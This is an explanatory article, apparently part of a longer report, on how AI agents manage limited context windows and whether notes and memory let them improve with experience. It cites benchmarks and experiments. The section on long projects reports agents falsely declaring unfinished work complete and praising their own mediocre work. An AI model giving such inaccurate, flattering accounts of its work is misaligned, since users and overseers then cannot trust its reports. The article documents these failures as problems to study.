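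## Can summaries, files and subagents replace a longer context?

An agent doesn't need its whole history in the context window if it can store most of that history elsewhere and retrieve the right part when needed. Packer and colleagues built an early system of this kind, MemGPT, in 2023. They compared it to an operating system, which lets a computer run programs too big for its fast memory by moving data to and from the disk. In MemGPT, as Sandlund describes it, the model calls functions that move information between the context window and an outside store.

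The comparison is imperfect. An operating system automatically detects when a program needs data stored on disk and fetches an exact copy. An agent has to infer that something is missing before it searches, and it may find only a summary. Both differences affect the methods developers now use when a single long job no longer fits in the context window.

### Six ways to keep the context short

The least disruptive method is to clear old tool results, which Anthropic calls context editing. When the context nears its limit, the harness deletes the oldest file contents and test logs but keeps the rest of the conversation. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* recommends this as one of the safest options, because an agent rarely needs the raw output of a command it ran long ago. If it does, it can usually rerun the command, although the result may differ if the code has changed.

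Compaction goes further and replaces the conversation itself with a summary. Claude Code prompts the model to keep design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details in the summary, then continues with that summary and the five files it opened most recently. Before summarizing, it tries steps that need less computation, such as shortening large tool outputs, according to Tirmazi and colleagues.

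An agent can write down what matters in files while it still has the details in context. Anthropic's developer guide *Memory tool* describes an agent that first lists the files in its memory directory and opens the relevant ones, then records its progress as it works. Its standing instructions include the warning "Your context window might be reset at any moment". After a reset, it reads the notes and carries on. A Claude agent that played Pokémon used notes to keep exact counts over thousands of steps, and to record maps and which attacks worked on which opponents.

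Retrieval leaves documents outside the context until the agent needs them. In the older version, software finds passages similar in meaning to the user's question and adds them before the model starts. Many agents now do the searching themselves, keeping only file paths, saved queries or web links in context and opening the material when it becomes relevant. Claude Code combines the two approaches by loading a file of standing notes at the start and searching for everything else. Searching during the job is slower, and an agent without good guidance can fill its context with unhelpful results.

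An agent can also hand part of the job to a subagent, usually another copy of the same model with an empty context. For example, a subagent might read 50,000 tokens of code to find where a program handles payments, and the main agent would see only its report of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens.

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, combine several of these ideas. Their harness stores the entire input as a variable in a Python session, and the work then proceeds as follows:

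1. The model receives only a brief description of the input, such as its length and first few words.
2. It writes code to inspect the input, search it or cut it into pieces.
3. The code can call a language model on each piece, inside a loop if necessary, and save the answers in other variables.
4. The harness runs the code and shows the model a short extract of anything it prints.
5. The model writes more code until it stores a final answer.

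A single loop can start thousands of calls without passing any of the text through the main model's context. An ordinary agent has to write subagents' instructions one by one, so it can delegate only a few jobs.

| Method | What stays in the context | How the agent can recover a missing detail |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing tool results | The conversation without old outputs | Run the command or open the file again |
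| Compaction | A summary | Search the saved transcript, if the harness allows it |
| Notes in files | Whatever notes the agent has opened | Open another note, if it wrote the detail down |
| Retrieval | Selected passages | Search again |
| Subagents | Short reports | Send another subagent |
| Recursive language models | Code and short extracts | Run more code on the stored input |

### What outside storage makes possible

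A model that reads a text of bounded length has a finite number of possible inputs. If it always gives the same output for the same input, it is equivalent to a finite automaton, a very limited kind of computer. For example, a finite automaton can't check that the brackets match in programs of unlimited length, because they might be nested more deeply than it can count.

Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, proved that adding an outside memory removes this limit. His proof uses a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a fixed table of rules. Given enough time, it can carry out any computation that any computer can. The machine in his proof has 15 states and two symbols. Under one of its rules, if the machine is in state A and reads a 0, it writes a 0, moves one place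 to the right and goes into state B.

Schuurmans stored the Turing machine's tape in a lookup table outside the model and wrote one prompt for each state. A small program inserts the current symbol into the prompt for the current state and sends it to Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google language model whose weights stay fixed. The model outputs the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. The program records these in the table and repeats the cycle until the machine halts. Only 29 different cases can arise, so he tested all of them, and the model got every one right.

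So in principle, a small context window doesn't limit what an agent can compute. But Schuurmans had to write the program himself, and the machine reads its tape one symbol at a time, which would be far too slow for real work. He also called the model's behaviour brittle. Some other models failed, and he couldn't get this one to handle "if, then, else" instructions reliably. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) says that using outside code to interpret the model's output weakens the result, and claims that language models are universal even without added memory. Neither proof is evidence that an agent will organise a large store well.

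### What a summary has to lose

The counting argument about models with a fixed-size state also applies to summaries. Suppose an agent runs ten tests, each of which can pass or fail, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of results. A 7-bit summary can take only 2⁷ = 128 forms, so on average eight sets of results share a summary. Any two of those sets differ on at least one test. If the user later asks about that test, the agent will give the same answer in both cases and be wrong in one of them.

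If the model that wrote the summary had known which test the user would ask about, it could have recorded the answer in one bit. The agent can also look up the answer if the test log is still on disk. Losing detail in the summary therefore does harm only when nobody foresaw the question and the agent can't, or doesn't, go back to the original.

In August 2026, Tirmazi and colleagues derived their minimum length for summaries by treating compaction as a communication problem. Alice sees the whole history and sends Bob one message, which he must use to answer a question that Alice hasn't seen. Computer scientists have studied such problems for decades. The shortest adequate summary is exactly as long as the shortest message that would let Bob answer, so the known limits on message length also apply to summaries.

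The paper also compares summarising with selecting which items to keep. Suppose a history could mention any of 1,024 items, each with a 10-bit name, and the agent must later list the ones that appeared. A summary can use one yes-or-no mark per possible item, or 1,024 bits. A method that can only keep or drop whole items may need 10,240 bits. A summary can therefore take much less space than a selection, but it can't go below the minimum.

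In another example, an agent records which outside packages a program uses. Later, the user supplies a list of packages with known security flaws and asks whether the program uses any of them. Since the user's list could include any package, the summary must identify every package the program uses, which takes about as much space as simply listing them. For 500 packages out of 4 million, the minimum is about 7,200 bits, or less than a kilobyte. A summary could easily include that, but the model might leave it out because it didn't expect the question.

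Tirmazi and colleagues then tested Anthropic's compaction service with Claude Opus 4.8. They put 15,000 web addresses in the context, about 500,000 tokens, and told the model it would later have to say whether particular addresses had been on the list. After compaction, they asked it 200 questions, half of them about addresses that weren't on the list. They ran the experiment three times with different samples. The error rates were 50.5, 53.5 and 55.5 per cent, no better than guessing. With the full list still in context, the error rate was 2 per cent.

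Each summary was only about 1,800 characters long and described general features of the list, such as its many fake PayPal pages. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for testing whether an item is in a set, would have been wrong about a third of the time at that size. It would need roughly seven times as much space, by the paper's formula, to match the 2 per cent error rate. So the model's summaries were poor even for their length, and the theory didn't require them to be that short. The paper stresses that it tested one service on one kind of question.

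A coding agent that had saved the addresses in a file could have answered each question with a single search, but only if it knew to search. In this experiment the questions made that obvious. When Claude Code undid Patel's optimisation, however, the summary had left out the reason for the optimisation, and nothing in the remaining text was likely to prompt a search.

### How much the methods help

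In September 2025, Anthropic tested two of the methods on an internal set of complex search tasks. *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that clearing old tool results improved performance by 29 per cent over the baseline, and that adding notes in files raised the improvement to 39 per cent. If those are relative gains, performance with both methods was about 8 per cent higher than with clearing alone. In a separate web-search test of 100 turns, clearing cut token use by 84 per cent and let agents finish jobs that would otherwise have run out of context. Anthropic did not publish the scores or the number of tasks, so these figures are only a rough guide.

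Zhang and colleagues published much more detail. They tested several harnesses on four kinds of task, using GPT-5, which they say has a context window of 272,000 tokens. In CodeQA, the model answers multiple-choice questions about a body of code. In BrowseComp+, it receives 1,000 documents and must combine information from several of them to answer a question. In OOLONG, it must classify almost every entry in a long list and combine the results. In OOLONG-Pairs, it must find all pairs of entries that meet a condition.

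| Harness | CodeQA (23,000 to 4.2 million tokens) | BrowseComp+ (6 to 11 million) | OOLONG (131,000) | OOLONG-Pairs (32,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Agent with keyword search | 22.0 | 51.0 | 38.0 | 24.7 |
| Compaction | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, input in the prompt | 18.0 | 0.0 | 32.0 | 3.1 |
| OpenCode, input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
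| Recursive, no calls to other models | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive, one level of calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Recursive, three levels of calls | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

The two rows for OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, give the clearest comparison because only the location of the input changed. Moving it from the prompt to a file raised the BrowseComp+ score from 0 to 94 per cent, on inputs more than twenty times the size of the context window. This score was slightly better than the recursive method's. For tasks that mainly involve finding information, an ordinary coding agent with a search command seems to be enough.

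The recursive method had a large advantage only on OOLONG-Pairs. GPT-5 alone scored almost nothing there, even with the whole input in context and filling no more than an eighth of its window. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of entries, so checking them one by one in text is impractical. A recursive model can call other models to classify the entries, save the labels in a variable and compare the pairs with ordinary code.

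Compaction may work better in practice than it does in the table, because Zhang and colleagues had the much smaller GPT-5-nano write the summaries to save money. OOLONG-Pairs has only 20 questions, so its scores are imprecise.

The recursive method with one level of calls cost an average of $0.99 per BrowseComp+ question, while feeding all the documents to GPT-5-mini would have cost an estimated $1.50 to $2.75. Some runs were very expensive, however, as the model struggled to find an answer. The method also depends on the model's ability to write correct code. Qwen3-Coder, an open model that made more syntax errors, scored 48 per cent on OOLONG with one level of calls but 26 per cent with two.

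Models can learn to use such harnesses better. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 1,000 examples of a larger model using the method on tasks unrelated to the four tests. Its scores on those tests rose by a median of 28 per cent.

### An agent that reads 8,000 tokens at a time

In October 2026, Sandlund went further and trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, to use a harness with just two tools. One reads a chosen stretch of the document, and the other starts a fresh copy of the model on a subtask. No copy can use more than 8,000 tokens of context.

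If the order of the text doesn't matter, the model divides the work in a tree structure. To count the complaints in a 64,000-token file of customer messages, for example, it gives each half to a new copy of itself, which divides its half again, until 16 copies have about 4,000 tokens each. Those copies count the complaints in their own stretches, and the others add up the totals. If a message crosses a boundary, only the copy whose stretch contains its beginning counts it. If order matters, such as when a value changes many times, each copy reads one stretch, updates the running result and passes the rest of the document to the next copy.

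Untrained models did badly with the same tools. Some read the whole document at once or passed the original question unchanged to a subagent. Claude Opus 4.6 divided documents more sensibly but started so many copies of itself that a test of 100 questions used up $300, and it still overcounted. Sandlund therefore trained his model on artificial examples of good delegation, with documents of at most about 14,000 tokens.

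On OOLONG-synth, which tests classifying and counting, he compared it with GPT-5.4, which had the full document in a million-token window:

| Document length (tokens) | 10,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 | 160,000 | 320,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, full document | 71.8 | 66.6 | 60.0 | 53.9 | 55.6 | 47.9 |
| Sandlund's model, 8,000 tokens at a time | 60.6 | 54.0 | 53.5 | 56.1 | 46.4 | 47.0 |

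Sandlund concludes that his model matches GPT-5.4 on documents of more than 40,000 tokens. His model scored 9 points lower at 160,000 tokens, but with only 30 questions at each length, that gap could be chance. The small model reads only a fraction of the text at a time yet comes close to a much stronger one, partly because GPT-5.4's score fell by a third as the documents grew.

On RULER, an easier test on which GPT-5.4 stayed at about 95 per cent, Sandlund's model found planted facts every time, even at 320,000 tokens. But when it had to name the most common words in a text, its score fell from 100 per cent at 10,000 tokens to 18 per cent at 320,000. Although the model had the question from the start, it chose a way of combining its copies' findings that discarded information about words that were common overall but didn't stand out locally. A subagent's report is itself a summary, so it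 can lose details that matter only in combination with other reports.

### GPT-6 Astra and the two harnesses

The largest effect of a harness on a leading model comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, where a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The levels of a game build up over many turns, so what a model retains from one call to the next matters a great deal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the same model under two harnesses.

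With the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. ARC Prize uses this harness for every company's models so their scores are comparable. The second harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed for its own model. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and applies compaction when the conversation gets long. The best scores were 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter.

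| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

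The two best scores come from different effort levels, so the fairest comparison is between scores in the same row. At maximum effort, the gap is 36 points. Astra's weights were the same in both cases, so that gap, more than a third of the test, depended on what the harness passed on.

ARC Prize praises the precision of Astra's notes and describes a compact shorthand that Astra invented for each game. One note recorded the turn, the player's coordinates and direction, and that the player was carrying nothing. Even so, the notes were a poor substitute for the reasoning behind them. This gives some support to Patel's doubts about passing on text files, though here the problem arose within a single task, and existing software solved it.

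Raising the effort level usually helped with the Standard harness but hardly mattered with the Provider Adapter, where every score was already close to the maximum. On games that Astra solved under both, the Provider Adapter runs used 49 per cent fewer tokens. Under the Standard harness, Astra probably spent much of its effort on things it had already worked out.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of memory. Both harnesses provide some memory, and the Provider Adapter both preserves the reasoning and adds compaction. ARC Prize's table has no run with only one of these changes. OpenAI may also have trained Astra with the Provider Adapter's features, in which case the Standard harness would be unfamiliar to it as well as giving it less information. People outside OpenAI can't read the preserved reasoning, so they can't tell whether it contains facts about the game, unfinished plans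 or something else that better notes could have included.

ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. In a maze game, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict where the guards would move, and it kept them alongside its written notes. This illustrates Mowshowitz's point about storing skills outside the weights, though it covers only skills that an agent can turn into code.

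### What goes wrong in long projects

A job that lasts for days may need many compactions, so losses accumulate. If every compaction had a 90 per cent chance of preserving a particular detail, the detail would survive seven compactions less than half the time. Tirmazi and colleagues analyse only a single compaction and leave the effect of repeated ones as an open problem. OpenAI's Codex warns users after a compaction that long threads and repeated compactions can make the model less accurate. Notes in a file avoid this cumulative loss because they stay the same until someone edits them.

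Agents can also fail in ways other than losing facts. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) describes two typical failures when Claude Opus 4.5 worked across many context windows, even with compaction, on requests such as building a copy of the claude.ai website. The model often tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature. In the next session, it found undocumented, half-finished code and spent much of its time guessing what had happened and getting the basic program to run again. Later in a project, it sometimes started a new session, looked at what was already built and declared the whole job finished.

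Anthropic's remedy was to give each session a reliable record to start from. In the first session, which has its own instructions, the agent creates a progress log, a list of required features and a script to start the program. For the claude.ai copy, the list had more than 200 entries, all initially marked as failing. In each later session, the agent reads the log, works on one feature, tests it, leaves the code in working order and updates the record. It can see from the list how much work remains, and taking one feature at a time makes it less likely to run out of context partway through a feature. The team stored the list as JSON, a structured data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite it than a formatted text file, according to AI Engineer (2026), the website of a developers' conference.

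Anthropic concentrated on web applications and didn't claim to have found a general solution. VentureBeat reports that the company hadn't established whether one general agent or several specialised ones would work better.

In a follow-up in March 2026, Anthropic described another problem, which it called "context anxiety". Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish its work early when it seemed to be approaching the limit of its context. Compaction didn't fix this, so the harness cleared the context completely and gave a fresh agent a structured handover. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this, and Anthropic went back to one continuous session with automatic compaction. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic also stopped dividing the work into separate stages.

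These changes suggest that part of the earlier difficulty came from particular models rather than from short contexts themselves. But two other parts of the new harness remained useful. One agent expanded the user's short request into a full plan, and another tested the finished program and reported faults. Without the planner, the main agent built a less ambitious program. Anthropic also found that agents tended to praise their own mediocre work, a problem that better notes alone would not correct.

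## Do agents with persistent memory improve with experience?

An agent that keeps good notes on one job might do the next one better. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues argued in *Continual Learning Bench* (June 2026) that nobody had a good test of this, because most memory tests measure only whether a system can recall what it has read. An agent could recall every detail of its past jobs without getting better at the next one.

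### Separating learning from ability

A rising score doesn't prove that an agent is learning, since the later tasks may simply be easier. A high score doesn't prove it either, because the model may already have known the subject. Asawa and colleagues therefore run each agent twice on the same sequence of tasks. In one run, the agent keeps whatever it has stored. In the other, it meets every task as if it were the first. The difference between the two scores is the gain. To combine tasks with different scales, they divide the gain by the room for improvement:

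normalised gain = (average with memory − average without) / (highest possible average − average without)

An agent that scores 60 out of 100 without memory and 70 with it has a normalised gain of 25 per cent, because it made up 10 of the 40 points it was missing. An agent that scores 90 with or without memory is better at the job, but its gain is zero because it has learned nothing from experience.

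This comparison can't distinguish an agent that has learned how to do a kind of task from one that has stored the answer to a particular task. Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) separate the two in *Continual-ARC* by repeating tasks with new inputs and then testing the agent on tasks it has never seen. They point out that earlier agent benchmarks, including AgentCL by Shu and colleagues, use a fixed pool of problems that appear once or return unchanged.

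### When the same facts stay useful

In one of the six tasks that Asawa and colleagues designed, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of Amazon product reviews. The researchers gave the tables and columns unhelpful names, such as "vrf" for whether a review was verified, and stored prices in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share of those queries it leaves unused. Halfway through, the researchers rename the tables and change the format of some columns, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

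*The components of agent memory*, which Anthropic published on 6 November 2026, used this task. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.838 with memory and 0.655 without, and Sonnet 5.5 averaged 0.833 and 0.644. If the highest possible score is 1, memory closed about 53 per cent of the gap between Opus 5.5's score without memory and a perfect score. If Anthropic kept the benchmark's scoring, Opus 5.5 needed about 2.4 queries per question with memory and 5.2 without.

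This is a clear improvement from experience, with the weights fixed. But Anthropic was testing its own models, and the task suits written notes unusually well. For example, a note that electronics prices are in cents is short and exact, and it helps with every later question about those prices.

Across all six tasks, which also include forecasting disease outbreaks and working in an unfamiliar codebase, Asawa and colleagues found smaller gains with older models. The best agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in context, had a normalised gain of 25.4 per cent. The same model gained 18.2 per cent when it kept a notepad instead. ACE, a more elaborate system that updates a playbook of lessons after each task, gained 8.6 per cent and was the most expensive to run. Agents often gave too much weight to the last few tasks, or stuck to a wrong early conclusion after feedback had contradicted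 it.

Comparing the notepad with the full history comes close to the test of Patel's view proposed earlier. The notes preserved about 70 per cent of the gain, so some of it was lost, as Patel would expect, but much less than his saxophone story suggests. The result doesn't show whether the lost part was skill or just facts that the model failed to write down.

In a test with a much larger body of facts, Anthropic also had agents running on Opus 5 build a wiki from about 350,000 internal documents of Stainless, a software company it had bought in May. The documents came to 420 million tokens, well above the 250 million estimated earlier for a year of a coding agent's transcripts. *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026), from the Hungarian site Qubit, reports results on 25 test questions that the model answered using only the wiki. The model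 met 13 per cent of the grading criteria at first and 48 per cent after 128 working sessions on the wiki.

Searching the original documents without the wiki did slightly better, at 53 per cent (54 in IT之家's account), and the two together reached 61 per cent. The wiki was therefore a poor replacement for the originals but a useful guide to them, and it saved about 20,000 tokens per question. The wiki did better on a set of merger documents, where the questions required connecting several sources. Claude scored 87 per cent with its wiki and 73 per cent with direct search, according to Portfolio's *Az emberihez hasonló „álmodással” kísérletezik az Anthropic az AI-ügynökeinél* (2026). Both tests measure how well an agent can organise documents it is given, not whether it gets better at a job by doing it.

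### Twelve hours on one job

ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) tests whether agents learn within a single long job. Its 134 tasks range from software engineering to formal mathematics, and each gives the agent at least 12 hours. The agent can test its work as often as it likes, and can also submit it to a hidden judge that returns scores or comments. On a task to reconstruct the signal from the first detection of gravitational waves, an agent running GPT-5.5 raised its best score from 42.8 to 67.0 over 12 hours, though only 27 of its 224 submissions raised that score by at least a tenth of a point.

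Averaged over all the tasks, each model's best score so far closely follows an S-shaped curve:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

Here t is the time spent, S_max is the level at which the score flattens out, t_mid is the time needed to reach half of that level, and β sets how steep the curve is. ByteDance presents this as a scaling law of learning. The extremely close fit is weaker evidence of learning than it looks, because a best-so-far score can never fall, an average over 134 tasks is bound to be fairly smooth, and three other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well.

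An agent's best score can rise over time even if it only keeps guessing, so ByteDance compared one continuous 12-hour run of Claude Opus 4.8 with the best of six separate two-hour attempts on 17 tasks. The continuous run scored 43.0 and the best of the separate attempts 36.1. Some of that difference may have little to do with learning, because the continuous run also kept its files and could finish a half-built program, while each separate attempt had to start from nothing. A third run that kept the files but lost the conversation and notes would show how much the agent had learned about the problem.

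A larger context window also helped, even though the agents could keep files. After 12 hours, Opus 4.8 scored 4.4 points higher with a window of a million tokens than with one of 200,000.

The best-known claim in *EdgeBench* is that agents' learning speed doubles about every three months. ByteDance chose 18 tasks on which the models' first attempts scored similarly low, at around 7 points, and measured speed as the points gained in the first two hours. The gain grew about eightfold from GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. But models with similar first scores may still differ in ability. A better programmer gets more out of the same error message, so a model that has improved only at programming would also appear to learn faster. ByteDance ran all the tests itself, and nothing the agents learned carried over to another job.

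### Practice at a board game

Epoch AI's test uses Earthborne Rangers, a card-based board game obscure enough that models are unlikely to have learned it in training. The player assembles a deck, explores a wilderness and pursues up to 21 objectives. The tested part of the game takes an experienced person two to four hours. Agents get the rulebook, a card database and a map, and they can keep notes from one playthrough to the next.

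Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs. The main tactical problem was fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck and ends the day when the deck runs out. Random play loses 3.5 cards a round, and an expert loses about 0.6. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1, and practice didn't reduce their losses.

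The models in the study also explored very little. There are 32 broad types of deck, but the models spent between half and all of their practice on a single type. The best deck can allow twice the score of the worst, so a sensible player would spend the practice games trying different ones.

Epoch AI then gave the models a strategy guide with all the advice an experienced player could think of. They achieved 2 to 3.5 more objectives but were still far below that player's score of 20. An expert's notes should have helped more if poor notes had been the only problem, so these models were also bad at acting on good advice. Epoch AI later wrote a more detailed guide, with a recommended deck and step-by-step instructions. It reports that this guide had a larger effect but doesn't say how large, so the results from the first guide probably understate what models can do with the right notes.

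Newer models learn from practice. The benchmark's page, Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, describes a better measure introduced at the end of July. A model plays ten games, knowing that only the last two count. Its learning score is its best score in those two minus its best score when it gets only two games in total. At first, learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Opus 5.5 gained 5 objectives from the extra practice in one setting, and other leading models gained 2 or 3.

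GPT-6 Astra's results are harder to interpret as learning. Since its release, Epoch AI has seen leading models score above the median person on average, and occasionally match the best. Astra's scores jumped because it found how to exploit a card that bypasses much of the game, including managing fatigue, as the best human player had also done. On 22 September Epoch AI banned the card so that the test would measure learning more broadly than the discovery of one trick. Astra's published score comes from a run without the card. But a high score shows only that a model plays well, and Epoch AI's page doesn't give a separate learning score for Astra.

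These are probably the most trustworthy results showing improvement, because Epoch AI doesn't sell any of the models and now repeats each experiment at least five times. Results on the same game also went from no measurable learning to a substantial gain in about three months.

### False and outdated notes

A bad note can leave an agent worse off than no note. In another of Anthropic's experiments, Claude had to cross a cave system called Mt. Moon from west to east in Pokémon Red. Its notes wrongly placed a building, the Pokémon Center, on the eastern side. Whenever Claude left the building, it acted as though it had already crossed the mountain, and three times it dropped off the same ledge back onto the road it had come by. That run never reached the next city. Anthropic then had Claude check its notes against a transcript of the session. Claude found and corrected the mistake, and with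 the new note it reached the city in just under 2,000 steps, according to Qubit.

Anthropic calls this kind of review "dreaming" and made it a product feature in May. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes it as a scheduled process that looks for patterns in past sessions and tidies the agent's memory. According to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*, the process reads the existing notes and up to 100 past sessions, removes duplicates and outdated entries, and writes a new set of notes while leaving the old ones intact. The model's weights don't change. Because the model rereads the transcripts, it can catch errors that repeated summaries would have passed along.

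Dreaming takes computing power, so an agent can't recheck everything all the time. Qubit reports that Anthropic advises checking notes more often if they go out of date easily or if the agent uses them a lot. If the harness loads certain notes at the start of every job, a mistake in them will affect every job.

Generality Labs, which audited the board-game benchmark for Epoch AI, found similar problems there. Agents filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them. Generality Labs suggested making the agents reorganise their notes regularly, but Epoch AI declined because it considers keeping notes in order part of the ability it wants to measure.

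Writing less may help. Anthropic also compared two models over about 10,000 steps of Pokémon Red, each with a folder for notes:

| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 413, in 225 folders | 10 |
| Length of notes | Nearly a million characters | About 43,000 characters |
| Badges won | 1 | 4 |

At one point Sonnet 3.7 spent 17 steps creating and deleting files without making a move in Pokémon. Fable 5 wrote down strategies and the rules it had worked out, and left out things it could read off the screen, such as its money. But Thomas points out in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon* that each model had only one run. Fable 5 is also a much stronger model in other ways, so it might have won more badges than Sonnet 3.7 even if it had kept no notes.

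A correct note can become false when the world changes. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) reports that a search of an ordinary searchable store returns both the old value and the new one, and the model can't tell which is current. When the software replaces the old value as soon as a new one arrives, errors from using outdated values fall to about zero.

To update a stored fact, an agent has to recognise that two entries are about the same thing. In one experiment in *StaleBench* (2026), the model GLM-4.6 updated a store by comparing each new fact with the five most similar entries. A model reading from the store answered 98 per cent of questions correctly when the new facts used full names, but only 81 per cent when they used short forms, because the search often failed to find the entry that needed changing. Frequent rewriting is also risky. Lenton and colleagues cite a 2026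 experiment by Zhang and others in which a memory that the model kept rewriting helped at first and then made things worse.

### Storage, retrieval or judgement

An agent may fail to improve because it didn't save the right information, because the harness didn't retrieve it, or because the model didn't use it. Lenton and colleagues ran enough variations of their experiment to distinguish these causes.

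The tasks are ARC puzzles, in which the agent must work out a hidden rule that turns one grid into another. Over 200 rounds, each of 25 rules appears eight times, always with a new grid and often with long gaps between appearances. The agent gets one penalty point for each worked example it asks to see and one for each wrong answer, up to eight of each, and an unsolved puzzle counts as the full 16. After each answer, the agent learns only whether it was correct. An agent that remembers a rule should be able to solve later puzzles that use it without any penalty.

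Afterwards the researchers freeze the agent and test it on new grids, some with the 25 familiar rules and some with 100 rules it hasn't met. They calculate the share saved as

S = (U₀ − U) / U₀

where U₀ is the agent's average spending with its memory wiped before each puzzle and U is its average spending with memory. These are the savings on the familiar rules:

| What the agent keeps | Qwen3.5-9B | GLM-5.3 Flash | GPT-6 Luna, in three harnesses |
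|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever it chooses | −1% | 25% | Nothing measurable |
| Anything that might help, on instruction | 2% | 26% | 7% to 42% |
| One tested program per puzzle, on instruction | 3% | 74% | 62% to 72% |
| The worked examples, saved automatically | 37% | 44% | – |
| Programs, saved and run automatically | 65% | 81% | – |

Automatically saving the worked examples requires no judgement, yet it worked better than letting Qwen and GLM choose their own notes. None of the three harnesses kept the examples it had obtained.

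Lenton and colleagues looked at what each harness had stored. With GPT-6 Luna, the agent in the prime-agent harness never marked an entry as "global", which was required to keep it for later sessions. The openclaw harness never moved anything into its long-term store. The hermes-agent harness loaded its stored skills every time a puzzle came back, but they contained only general advice and produced no savings. GLM wrote down a rule for every puzzle, but prime-agent showed it only six entries at a time, selected before the next puzzle was known. As a result, the model saw the rule only 40 of the 154 times a puzzle came back.

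GLM's problem was therefore mostly retrieval, which better software could fix. Luna's was mostly that nobody had told the agents what was worth saving. Once the agents were told to write a program for each puzzle, test it on the examples and reuse it, the same model in the same harnesses saved more than 60 per cent. No agent ran short of storage. Letta, which sells memory software for agents, similarly argues in *towards agents that learn* that models are excellent at using context but don't reliably write notes that will help with future tasks.

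However, the people who wrote the instructions had in effect already worked out what the agent should learn. They knew that a short program can capture each rule and that the worked examples are enough to check it. In a biology laboratory or an editing suite, working out what to learn may be most of the difficulty. Good notes also weren't enough for the weakest model, Qwen, which saved only 34 per cent when GLM wrote its notes and both had the instructions, and about 1 per cent when only GLM had them.

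On unfamiliar rules, no form of stored notes or programs produced a measurable saving. The two sets of puzzles share many basic operations, so an agent could in principle have collected these during the first 200 rounds and reused them on new rules, but none did. Training the model's weights did help with new rules, as the next section discusses.

Most of the runs behind these findings used fairly small models on the easiest of three sets of puzzles, and Lenton and colleagues expect that stronger models may need less guidance. Some of prime-agent's tools, including one for refining its notes, also failed to load in their runs. By contrast, Anthropic's more capable models did better when the researchers told them only that they could take notes for later tasks and let them decide what to write, according to Qubit. If both results hold up, models acquire judgement about what to save as they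 get stronger, which would fit Epoch AI's rising learning scores.

### Why the results differ

The experiments disagree partly because they gave agents very different things to learn.

| Experiment | What was worth keeping | Feedback | Effect of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database questions, Opus 5.5 | Names and formats | The result of each query | About half as many queries |
| One long job, Opus 4.8 | Files and findings | The agent's own tests and a judge | 43.0 points instead of 36.1 |
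| Board game, July models | Tactics and choice of deck | Objectives reached over a long game | None |
| Board game, October models | Tactics and choice of deck | Objectives reached over a long game | 2 to 5 more objectives |
| Returning puzzles, agent's own notes | A rule for each puzzle | Right or wrong | 0 to 25% saved |
| Returning puzzles, prescribed programs | A program for each puzzle | Right or wrong, plus a test on examples | 62% to 74% saved, but only 3% with Qwen |

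Clear feedback makes a lesson easier to find. A database query shows at once whether a column contains what the agent expected. In the board game, the agent has to work out whether a poor score came from the deck, the route or a wasted card in the second round. A lesson is also more useful when it applies often. Almost every database question uses the same few conventions, whereas a note about one puzzle helps only when that puzzle comes back.

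The form of the memory seems to matter for a similar reason. An agent can run a program before saving it to see whether it works, but it can't easily test general advice. The agents in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) keep most of their memory as scripts, and only their notes are in prose. It's less clear how an agent could store something like a film editor's taste as a program.

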